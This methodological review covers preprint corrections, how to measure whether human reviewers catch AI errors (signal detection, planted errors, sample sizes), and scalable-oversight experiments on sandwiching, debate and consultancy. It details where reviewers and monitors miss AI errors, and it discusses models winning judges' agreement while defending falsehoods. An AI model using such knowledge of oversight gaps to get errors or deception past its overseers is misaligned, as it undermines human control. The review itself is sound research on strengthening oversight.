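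Stanković and colleagues call the dataset from Kosmyna's team valuable and ask for a clearer analysis of it. Nothing in their critique suggests that the data are unreliable. Checking the design wouldn't have exposed the problem with Toner-Rodgers's paper, because it described a large randomised rollout, which is what a sceptical reader hopes to see. When a study uses confidential company data, someone independent needs to confirm that the company, the participants and the records exist.

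### Whether corrections catch up

The main argument for preprints is that criticism comes early, while researchers can still use it. Gold, in *a masterclass in scientific skepticism*, describes a podcast episode in which a neuroscientist and a psychologist criticized the methods of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* in detail 20 days after the preprint appeared. Stanković and colleagues followed with a detailed list of errors to fix about seven months after the preprint. At a journal, only two or three reviewers might have seen the paper by then.

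On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers now call the study preliminary and have replaced the "likely decrease in learning skills" with a need to explore "potential changes". But in October 2025, four months after the paper was posted, the arXiv record still listed only the original version.

The doubts have spread unevenly among later papers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites the critique, while *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) calls the experiment a "landmark". *Prober.ai* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching argumentative writing, attributes to the study a finding that the effect persisted when participants were told to use the AI as a "thinking partner", but Kosmyna and colleagues gave nobody that instruction.

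The press covered the Toner-Rodgers withdrawal better. The Decoder reported both the original findings and MIT's later statement, so at least some of the same readers could learn of both. Journalists are more likely to report that a university has disowned a paper than that a paper's correction for multiple tests is unclear, and most faults in research on reliance are more like the unclear correction.

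Studies from the pandemic, when journalists used preprints heavily, suggest that news stories often don't warn readers that a preprint's findings are uncertain. Fleerackers and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, found that only about half of the preprint stories they analysed emphasised this uncertainty.

Waiting for peer review might not have helped those readers much, though. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared biomedical preprints with their journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of others, and most of the changes didn't alter the main message. The sample included only preprints that reached a journal, so the comparison doesn't cover papers that reviewers rejected. Research on reliance gives little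 reason to expect more from review, since the CHI papers with a median of 18 participants had all passed it.

Preprints are worth keeping, but researchers who publicise one have a duty to correct it where its readers will look. Betts links to the arXiv page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which shows the newest version by default. Everyone who follows that link would see a revised abstract, even if they came from an article that is never updated.

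## How to measure whether a reviewer catches AI errors

Oversight quality is how well a person reviewing AI output catches errors without rejecting sound output, with each mistake weighted by how serious it is. To measure it, researchers need outputs they already know to be right or wrong, because the errors a reviewer misses in ordinary work often go unrecorded. They then calculate the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs the reviewer flags).

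### One reviewer and 200 outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI-written summaries of medical records, and ten of the summaries contain an error. The reviewer flags six of those ten and 19 of the 190 correct summaries, so the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

Accuracy can make a useful review look worse than no review, because it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The reviewer judged 177 of the 200 summaries correctly, or 88.5%, while someone who accepted all of them unread would score 95%. But if a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, accepting all 10 errors does 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm, while the reviewer's 4 missed errors and 19 false alarms do 4 × 20 + 19 = 99.

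That conclusion depends on how harmful a missed error is relative to a false alarm. Using the reviewer is better than accepting every summary if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful. Above about 43 times, rejecting every summary would be better.

The AI's error rate matters too. If only one summary in 200 were wrong, accepting everything would cost 20 units, and a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would cost about 28. At a cost ratio of 20, this reviewer reduces the loss only if more than about 0.8% of summaries are wrong. A trial therefore has to state both the costs and the error rate, e, that it expects in real use:

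loss per output = e × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which an organisation would have to add.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or just by flagging more outputs. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. In this theory, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every output and flags an output when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones.

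Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the reviewer above, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 1.53 and c about 0.51. Someone who flagged summaries at random would have a d′ of 0. The positive c means this reviewer flags sparingly.

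For a given sensitivity, the threshold that minimises the loss is

best c = ln[(share correct × cost of a false alarm) / (share wrong × cost of a miss)] / d′

In the example, this is ln(0.95 / 1) / 1.53, or about −0.03. The reviewer should flag far more summaries.

| Policy | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95% | 200 |
| Reject everything | 5% | 190 |
| The reviewer (c = 0.51) | 88.5% | 99 |
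| Same sensitivity, best threshold (c = −0.03) | 77% | 86 |

With the best threshold, the reviewer would catch about 79% of errors and flag 23% of correct summaries. The loss would fall by 13 units without any improvement in the reviewer's ability, although accuracy would fall by more than 11 percentage points.

An explanation could affect either measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, raises the possibility that a long record of an AI's working might lower d′ by making errors seem more convincing, or lower c by giving the overseer more to doubt.

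The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally among wrong and correct outputs. If some errors are blatant and others subtle, it varies more among the wrong ones, and d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport security officers. When instructed to flag bags more readily, the officers had a lower d′, but an alternative measure stayed constant:

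d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of suspicion for harmless bags divided by that for bags with a prohibited item. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, s was about 0.5. If the same value applied to the medical summaries, the reviewer could lower the threshold for flagging until 20% of correct summaries were flagged and catch 68% of errors. The reviewer's d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.31, even though their ability to tell correct summaries from incorrect ones had not changed.

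Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s set to 0.5 alongside d′ when researchers can't estimate s. Reporting both makes sense here because AI errors also differ in difficulty, but 0.5 may not be the right value for text or code. Researchers can estimate s for their own task by having reviewers rate their confidence in each decision.

### How many errors and reviewers

Ten errors are too few to judge one reviewer. Catching six is compatible with a true hit rate from about 31% to 83%, and the standard error of d′ is about 0.42. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and flags 5% of correct cases. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 would reduce it to 0.16. The extra correct cases help because,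 at a 5% rate, 100 correct cases produce only about five false alarms.

A trial that compares two groups of reviewers can pool their answers. The power formula used earlier for averages has a counterpart for percentages:

errors per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70% with 80% power takes about 354 reviewed errors per group if all answers are independent. If each reviewer sees ten errors and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, that number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about 990 reviewed errors, or 99 people. At an error rate of 5%, each person has to check 200 outputs to see ten errors, so a two-group trial needs almost 40,000 checks.

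A higher hit rate wouldn't prove that reviewers had become better at spotting errors, because they could also raise it by flagging more outputs. If they went from 60% to 70% this way, with the same d′, their false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to about 16%. The trial could easily detect that increase with 190 correct outputs per person.

The 99 people are enough for a conclusion about the particular errors in the trial. A conclusion about AI errors in general also has to allow for the choice of errors, and simple formulas soon become unwieldy. Researchers can simulate the trial instead:

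1. Create imaginary reviewers who differ in sensitivity and threshold, and imaginary errors that differ in difficulty, using a pilot study to choose realistic amounts of variation.
2. Give the new tool an assumed effect, which may be larger for some reviewers and errors than for others.
3. Draw a sample of reviewers and errors, generate their answers, and analyse them exactly as planned for the real trial.
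4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

A rough calculation shows how much a study's power depends on the number of different errors it uses. Suppose the tool's ten-point benefit varies across errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If all 198 reviewers see the same ten errors, power falls from 80% to about 39%, and an unlimited number of reviewers would raise it only to about 56%. If each reviewer instead sees ten errors drawn from a pool of 100, power is about 73%, and 120 reviewers per group would bring it back to 80%.

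### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports have long tested their security officers with planted threats. Software called threat image projection inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage and records whether the officer notices them. At many airports under European Union rules, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

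Planted threats have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images from an airport. After adjusting for an oversampling of missed images, they found that 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags. Officers at the airport caught 88% of projected images overall. If they caught every unrealistic one, their hit rate on the realistic ones was only about 82%.

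The airport measure is also incomplete, because an officer can raise a hit rate by sending more bags for a search. A trial of oversight should therefore plant correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so that it can measure false alarms. If the trial relied instead on outputs that researchers had only assumed to be correct, any real errors reviewers found in them would count as false alarms.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They planted the cases over nine months, under fictitious names and identity numbers, among those read by 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part. The system identified a case as planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, and no radiologist reported recognising one before then.

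*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues that planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

The method can also test a whole chain of safeguards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past a company's AI monitors and human reviewers. If the monitors flag 80% of flaws and reviewers, who see only flagged outputs, act on 60% of those, 52% of flaws get through. Companies should report false alarms too, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every flaw but give reviewers more outputs than they could check.

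Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that researchers plant. A hospital that plants wrong drug doses won't learn whether its doctors notice when an allergy has been left out.

### Why rare errors are missed more often

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target present in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. The participants missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

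The hospital experiment suggests that experts are affected as well. The planted cases raised the share of screened women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

The reported significance test seems to treat the six readers' answers to the same 50 cancers as independent, which makes the p-value too small. A crude test that counts each cancer once would still give a p-value of about 0.03. But rarity may not explain the whole difference, because one round took place during ordinary work and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue, plausibly, that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, but the radiologists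 may also have been busier or interrupted more often. The laboratory experiments, which varied only how common the target was, make rarity a likely cause of at least part of the gap.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect. Even novices were no more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

Rarity mainly seems to make people flag less. In the hospital experiment, the false-alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that wasn't significant. The criterion c, which is higher when people flag less, works out to about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory. Sensitivity (d′) may also have been lower in ordinary work, at 1.37 compared with 1.79, but the ordinary-work estimate has a standard error of almost 0.3.

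Planting many errors can change the behaviour that the trial is supposed to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) deliberately used frequent targets to change how people searched. Participants looked through artificial images for a target that was present 4% of the time, and in one condition extra images with known targets raised this to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and received feedback on them. They caught more of the ordinary targets but also gave more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (d′). Only 13 people searched under both conditions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of medical laboratory staff and one of airport officers, in which bursts of frequent targets did improve sensitivity.

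An organisation may welcome a shift towards flagging more. The reviewer of medical summaries was too reluctant to flag, and frequent planted errors might move their threshold closer to the best one. But for a researcher, the same shift means that a hit rate measured with frequent errors probably overstates the hit rate in ordinary work.

Testing reviewers at realistic error rates requires a large sample, though. According to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At the first rate, a reviewer would have to read about 680 summaries to encounter ten invented statements, and a group would have to read about 67,000 to encounter 990.

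A trial that compares two tools can use an error rate of perhaps 20%, because the distortion is the same in both groups. The difference between the tools may carry over to ordinary work even if the hit rates don't. A trial meant to measure the hit rate in ordinary work has to plant errors slowly, as in the hospital experiment. A compromise is to randomly assign reviewers to error rates of, say, 5% and 20%, using the same errors in both groups. This shows how much the error rate affects the hit rate over that range, but extrapolating to 1% would still be risky.

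### Many readers and many cases

Radiology studies often use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which every reader judges every case. This design suits tasks for which experts are scarce. Dratsch and colleagues used it in their mammography experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the supposed AI's first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, to establish its credibility.

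Since everyone sees the same cases, researchers can separate differences between readers from differences between cases. In a trial of a new tool, each reader judges every case with and without it, in sessions several weeks apart, and half of the readers start with the tool. The standard error of the tool's average effect is then approximately

√(V_readers / R + V_errors / E + V_rest / (R × E))

where R is the number of readers and E the number of errors. The first two V terms measure how much the tool's effect varies between readers and between errors, and the third covers everything else. The table assumes standard deviations of 10, 15 and 60 percentage points respectively and a true improvement of ten points in the hit rate.

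| Readers | Errors | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 4.7 points | 57% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 20 | 50 | 3.6 points | 79% |

Twenty experts can thus provide nearly as much power as the 240 reviewers in the earlier design. Each expert needs more time, however, because they have to read 50 cases the AI got wrong and a larger number it got right, all of them twice. The design also doesn't address how the errors are chosen. In the mammography experiment, 27 radiologists gave 324 answers to wrong suggestions, but on only 12 different mammograms.

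### Staggered rollout in workplaces

When an organisation plans to give a tool to everyone, researchers can randomise the order in which teams receive it. Each month another team starts using it, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison.

Comparing teams that have a new review tool with teams still waiting for it separates the tool's effect from changes that affect every team. Suppose undetected errors fall from 8 to 6 per 1,000 outputs in the teams with the tool, and from 8 to 7 in the waiting teams because the AI itself has improved. A before-and-after comparison of only the teams with the tool would suggest that it prevented two errors per 1,000, when it prevented one.

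*Poetic or Prosaic?* describes a staged rollout in which 30 primary care doctors received AI-drafted replies to patients between September 2023 and August 2024. A baseline period, when the doctors didn't see the drafts, provided a comparison. The study evaluated the drafts' use, quality and impact. It didn't test whether doctors caught planted errors, but a hospital could add such errors to a similar rollout.

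If a new tool helps reviewers find more naturally occurring errors, the number of recorded errors may rise even as the number that reach patients falls. Planting errors in the AI's output would solve this problem by giving every team a known number to find. For natural errors, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed each AI output, whether an AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and when someone discovered them. The discovery time is useful because a defect found after release is one that the review missed.

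The method's weakness is that it randomises teams rather than people, and most organisations have few teams. Managers may also want to start with the keenest team, which would defeat the purpose of randomising the order.

### Setting up the trial

The simplest trial of a review tool compares a group that uses the tool with a group that sees the same screen but has the tool switched off. Researchers should also score a policy of accepting every AI output and, if the tool is an automatic checker, the checker's verdicts alone.

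Gan and Gan offer a benchmark for reviewers who use a checker. If the person and the checker draw on independent evidence, their squared d′ values add. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a checker with a d′ of 2 should together reach √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5. If they reach only 2.1, the reviewer may be deferring to the checker too much, or they may both be noticing the same things. A checker that gives only a pass or fail conveys less information than one that gives a score, which can explain some of the shortfall.

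Reviewers should know that some outputs contain planted errors, and roughly how many, but neither they nor the staff running the sessions should know which ones. A flag should count as a hit only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, not if they object to the wrong sentence. Where this requires judgement, the scorers shouldn't know which group a reviewer was in. In a real workplace, someone also has to make sure every planted error is removed before anyone acts on it.

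A study should pay reviewers according to the same costs it uses to judge their results. With a cost ratio of 20, each reviewer could start with a $10 bonus and lose $1 for every missed error and 5 cents for every false alarm. The reviewer in the example would keep $5.05. Someone who accepted all 200 summaries would keep nothing, and someone who rejected them all would keep 50 cents.

Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative for studies in which people dispute how much worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a correct one. Participants state the probability that each output is wrong and are paid by a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting earns the most on average. Researchers can apply any ratio between the two harms afterwards. At a ratio of 20, a reviewer should reject an output if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

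The software should log every decision, the time it took, the reviewer's confidence and what the reviewer opened or edited. Time and confidence don't measure whether the reviewer catches errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display for checking the work of AI agents helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

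Using saved outputs and a fixed version of any AI in the tool keeps conditions the same for all participants. The preregistration should state the main outcome, the cost ratio, the expected error rate, the rules for excluding participants, and what happens when a reviewer finds a real error in an output that was supposed to be correct. The simulation code can serve as the analysis plan because it already contains the analysis.

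The published data should have one row per decision, with codes identifying the reviewer and the output, so that others can check whether a few easy errors produced the result. A team that wants to reuse its planted errors can withhold their text until it stops using them.

### The 33 guidelines of 2026

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns much of this advice into a checklist of 33 guidelines for randomised trials of how access to AI affects people. They include measuring participants' skills before assignment, choosing one primary outcome in advance, giving the control group an equivalent interface, tracking who actually used AI, and sharing data and code. Most of these are established practice in other fields, and a team that followed them would avoid many of the faults described in earlier sections.

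The most contentious recommendation is a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold would reduce the share of discoveries that are false. Suppose researchers test 100 review tools, of which ten work, with 80% power. At the usual threshold, they would expect eight true discoveries and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries would be false. At the stricter threshold, about 5% would be false.

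Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more people. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4 when nothing better is known, which means 167 to 296 people per group instead of 99 to 175. The comparison of hit rates needs 168 reviewers per group instead of 99. If the errors come from a pool of 100 and the tool's effect varies between them as above, the number of reviewers per group doubles from 120 to 240, because extra reviewers can't reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of errors.

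A team that adopts the threshold without recruiting more people would have about 50% power, and its significant results would overstate the true effect by about 29% on average. Expert reviewers are hard to recruit, so nearly every honestly reported result from studies of them could count as a failure under the threshold.

The guidelines soften the rule by having researchers treat p-values as a continuum and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". They also allow a weaker threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. The exception for replications is reasonable, since the claim is no longer new. The exception for large preregistered studies is odd, because large studies can most easily have enough power at the strict threshold. With 666 people per group, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.2 at 0.005.

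Requiring the threshold makes sense before a hospital or regulator relies on a new claim, but not before a journal publishes the study. Requiring it for publication would worsen the bias toward publishing significant results.

The larger problem for trials of oversight is that none of the 33 guidelines covers how many AI errors each person should see or how researchers should choose them. A trial could follow every guideline, recruit 300 people per group and show them all the same four errors, yet still reveal little about whether people catch other errors.

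The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. It also argues that teams with less money shouldn't use a reduced version, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. This is true of fatal flaws such as unequal exclusions, but a small team can also make its trial cheaper by asking a narrower question.

### A cheap version and a high-stakes version

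A company needs to know which review screen helps people more when it is choosing between two, and how many dangerous errors get through when it relies on reviewers to stop them.

| | Cheap version | High-stakes version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two screens is better? | How many serious errors do reviewers miss, and does a new checker help? |
| Reviewers | 240 people recruited online, 120 per screen | The 40 people who do the job |
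| Material | 50 saved outputs each, ten of them wrong | Ordinary work, with 20 planted errors and 20 planted correct outputs per reviewer over 40 weeks |
| Source of errors | A pool of 100 real AI mistakes | Mistakes that experts consider dangerous, including some from near misses |
| Comparison | Random assignment to a screen | Teams receive the checker in random order |
| Main result | Difference in loss between the screens | Hit and false-alarm rates in real work |

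If the cheap version takes an hour and pays $12, participants cost $2,880 plus bonuses. Under the assumptions above, this version can detect a ten-point difference in hit rates. Participants need to understand the material, so the outputs might be summaries of short news articles rather than medical records. The result would help the company choose a screen but wouldn't show how often its own staff miss errors.

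In the high-stakes version, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs a week sees one planted error every two weeks, which adds only half a percentage point to the error rate. The 40 reviewers see 800 planted errors in total. If they catch 60%, the company can estimate its current reviewers' hit rate to within about 3 percentage points. For similar reviewers hired later, the margin is about 7 points. Testing the new checker is harder because each team reviews only some of its planted errors before the checker arrives. The company should therefore simulate the rollout before deciding how long to run it.

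Afterwards, the reviewers should look again at the errors they missed, mixed with other errors in a session where errors are common. In the hospital experiment, all six radiologists in the later session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. People can see errors like these when they expect them, so shorter shifts or more frequent planted errors might help. If reviewers miss an error in both settings, they probably need training or a better checker.

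## Testing oversight of AI that knows more than the reviewer

A planted error is a fair test only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise it. A reviewer who has never studied medicine may be unable to tell whether an AI is right to recommend an operation. Researchers call the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors *scalable oversight*. To test it, they need correct answers that the reviewer can't see, which might come from a hidden text, a panel of specialists or a computer program.

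Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design, sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts assess the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the model. A method that closes this gap where experts can check the work might also succeed where no expert exists.

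Many experiments with human judges test debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

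### Debates with human judges

In the most recent experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between two statements about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. Among the 92 who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a single copy, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

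After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. But the group's initial accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it would have improved on average even if everyone had just guessed again. Final accuracy was 58%, which isn't significantly above 50% (p ≈ 0.18). That is 9 points higher than the final accuracy of the people who questioned one adviser, with an interval from −6 to 24 points.

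Two other groups in the study also read debates and answered before discussing them. With these groups included, 324 people read debates, and their final accuracy was 59%, clearly better than guessing. They scored 10 points higher than people who had the single adviser, but the interval is still wide, from −2 to 22, because only 80 people had that adviser.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The debate and single-adviser conditions had separate surveys, and pay averaged £16.93 an hour for the first and £11.48 for the second. Across the whole study, the researchers kept 507 of about 690 participants, excluding some for failing an attention check that came after the debate or consultation. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts verify them.

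Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had a better answer key in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, drawn from COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Their 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed 121 claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debate and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy.

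Judges completed an average of seven to nine sessions of each kind. If the correlation between repeated answers is one sixth, the value used earlier, the 10-point gap between the final scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that debate helped some judges more than others is weaker. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 5 among sceptics, but that 10-point difference has a standard error of at least 6 points. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

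### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people deciding whether to accept one model's answer are in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In ordinary use, however, the model chooses which answer to defend, and a good model usually chooses the right one. Researchers call consultancy in which the model makes this choice *open consultancy*.

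Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, which allows a rough comparison. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 79%.

| What debate is compared with | Accuracy without debate | Result for debate (70%) |
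|---|---|---|
| The judges' own first answers | 63% | 7 points better |
| An adviser assigned a side, right about half the time | 60% | 10 points better |
| An adviser free to choose, right 90% of the time (estimate) | 79% | 9 points worse |
| Accepting that adviser's answers unread | 90% | 20 points worse |

The free adviser outperforms debate once it is right more than about 70% of the time. This threshold is only an estimate, because a model's sincere mistakes may be more or less convincing than falsehoods it has to defend. Judges would probably also defer to the adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

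Debate may still be the better way to train a model. If training rewards a model for convincing the judge, it matters how much more often the model succeeds by telling the truth than by deceiving. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring this difference. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debaters convinced the judge 70% of the time when they defended the truth and 30% when they defended a falsehood, a difference of 40 points. Consultants convinced the judge 84% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference of 21 points. These results therefore support using debate for training and a reliable single adviser for getting answers.

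### AI help with checking an answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used open consultancy as the control condition in a preregistered trial. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Domain experts had written or verified the questions. All participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right for 36 of the 48 questions, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

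Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The spread of scores implies an interval for the list's effect from about 3 points worse to 1 point better, so the list almost certainly gave no useful improvement on this set of questions. The result may not apply to better guidance, because experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

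Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which scored 75%. Ten other people searched the web without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. But the interval for that average runs from 64% to 82%, and the researchers had not randomly assigned these people to this condition.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. A non-expert who finds no contradiction in 20 minutes of searching has only weak evidence that an answer is right.

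An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues was closer to debate. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had got one of the four wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger than the other group's.

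The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although that analysis was unplanned and each person saw only one such question. In 72 cases, participants got the right answer despite the model's original mistake. In 20 of those, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so these participants may not have caught any error.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model.

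Experts also need help when they check AI output, and noticing an error does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, yet they revised their own ratings at nearly the same rate whether the AI was wrong (21%) or right (17%). The AI's assessments had little influence on the final ratings, even though the experts could partly tell which ones to trust.

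Some tasks have no answer key, and the best available judge may be the person who did the work. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked the people who wrote 44 economics meta-analyses to rank three AI reports on their own papers without knowing which tool had produced which. Havranek and Irsova had built the debate tools behind two of the reports and expected them to win, but they concluded that debate probably did not make the feedback more useful. They warn against replacing the author with an AI judge, but authors can also misjudge a report. Their rankings measure how useful a report seems, and an author may undervalue one that exposes a serious mistake.

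### The first sandwiching test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first small test of sandwiching. Participants used a chatbot to answer specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story, with only five minutes for each story question. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. With the model's help, they scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

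Five people worked on each task, but the results include only four. The researchers excluded one person per task who had scored far higher than the others without the model (84% compared with 57% on the exam questions). They argued that someone who already has the necessary knowledge doesn't belong in a test of non-experts. The reason is sensible, but they applied it after seeing the scores. With four people per task, the results may not apply to other non-experts.

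The participants may also have succeeded without checking the model's answers. Suppose a chatbot is right on 65% of every kind of question, and a person knows 30% of the answers for certain. If the person answers those and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, they will get 75.5% right (30% + 0.65 × 70%). That beats the chatbot by about 10 points, but the advantage disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question the person can.

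Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with the wrong one. People probably also send more messages about difficult questions, so this difference doesn't prove that participants were deferring to the model. Researchers could test for the strategy by recording people's unaided answers and confidence, then calculating the score people would get if they kept their confident answers and accepted the model's answer to everything else.

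### Stories that the judge cannot read

Other researchers have given debaters a story that the judge can't read, or has too little time to read, so that the debaters know more than the judge. In two early papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about such stories.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Julian Michael recalls in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of New York University's debate team for the experiment. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and selected quotations from the story. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one person assigned an answer to defend. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes about 256 independent judgements per condition, and more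 if each person judges many debates.

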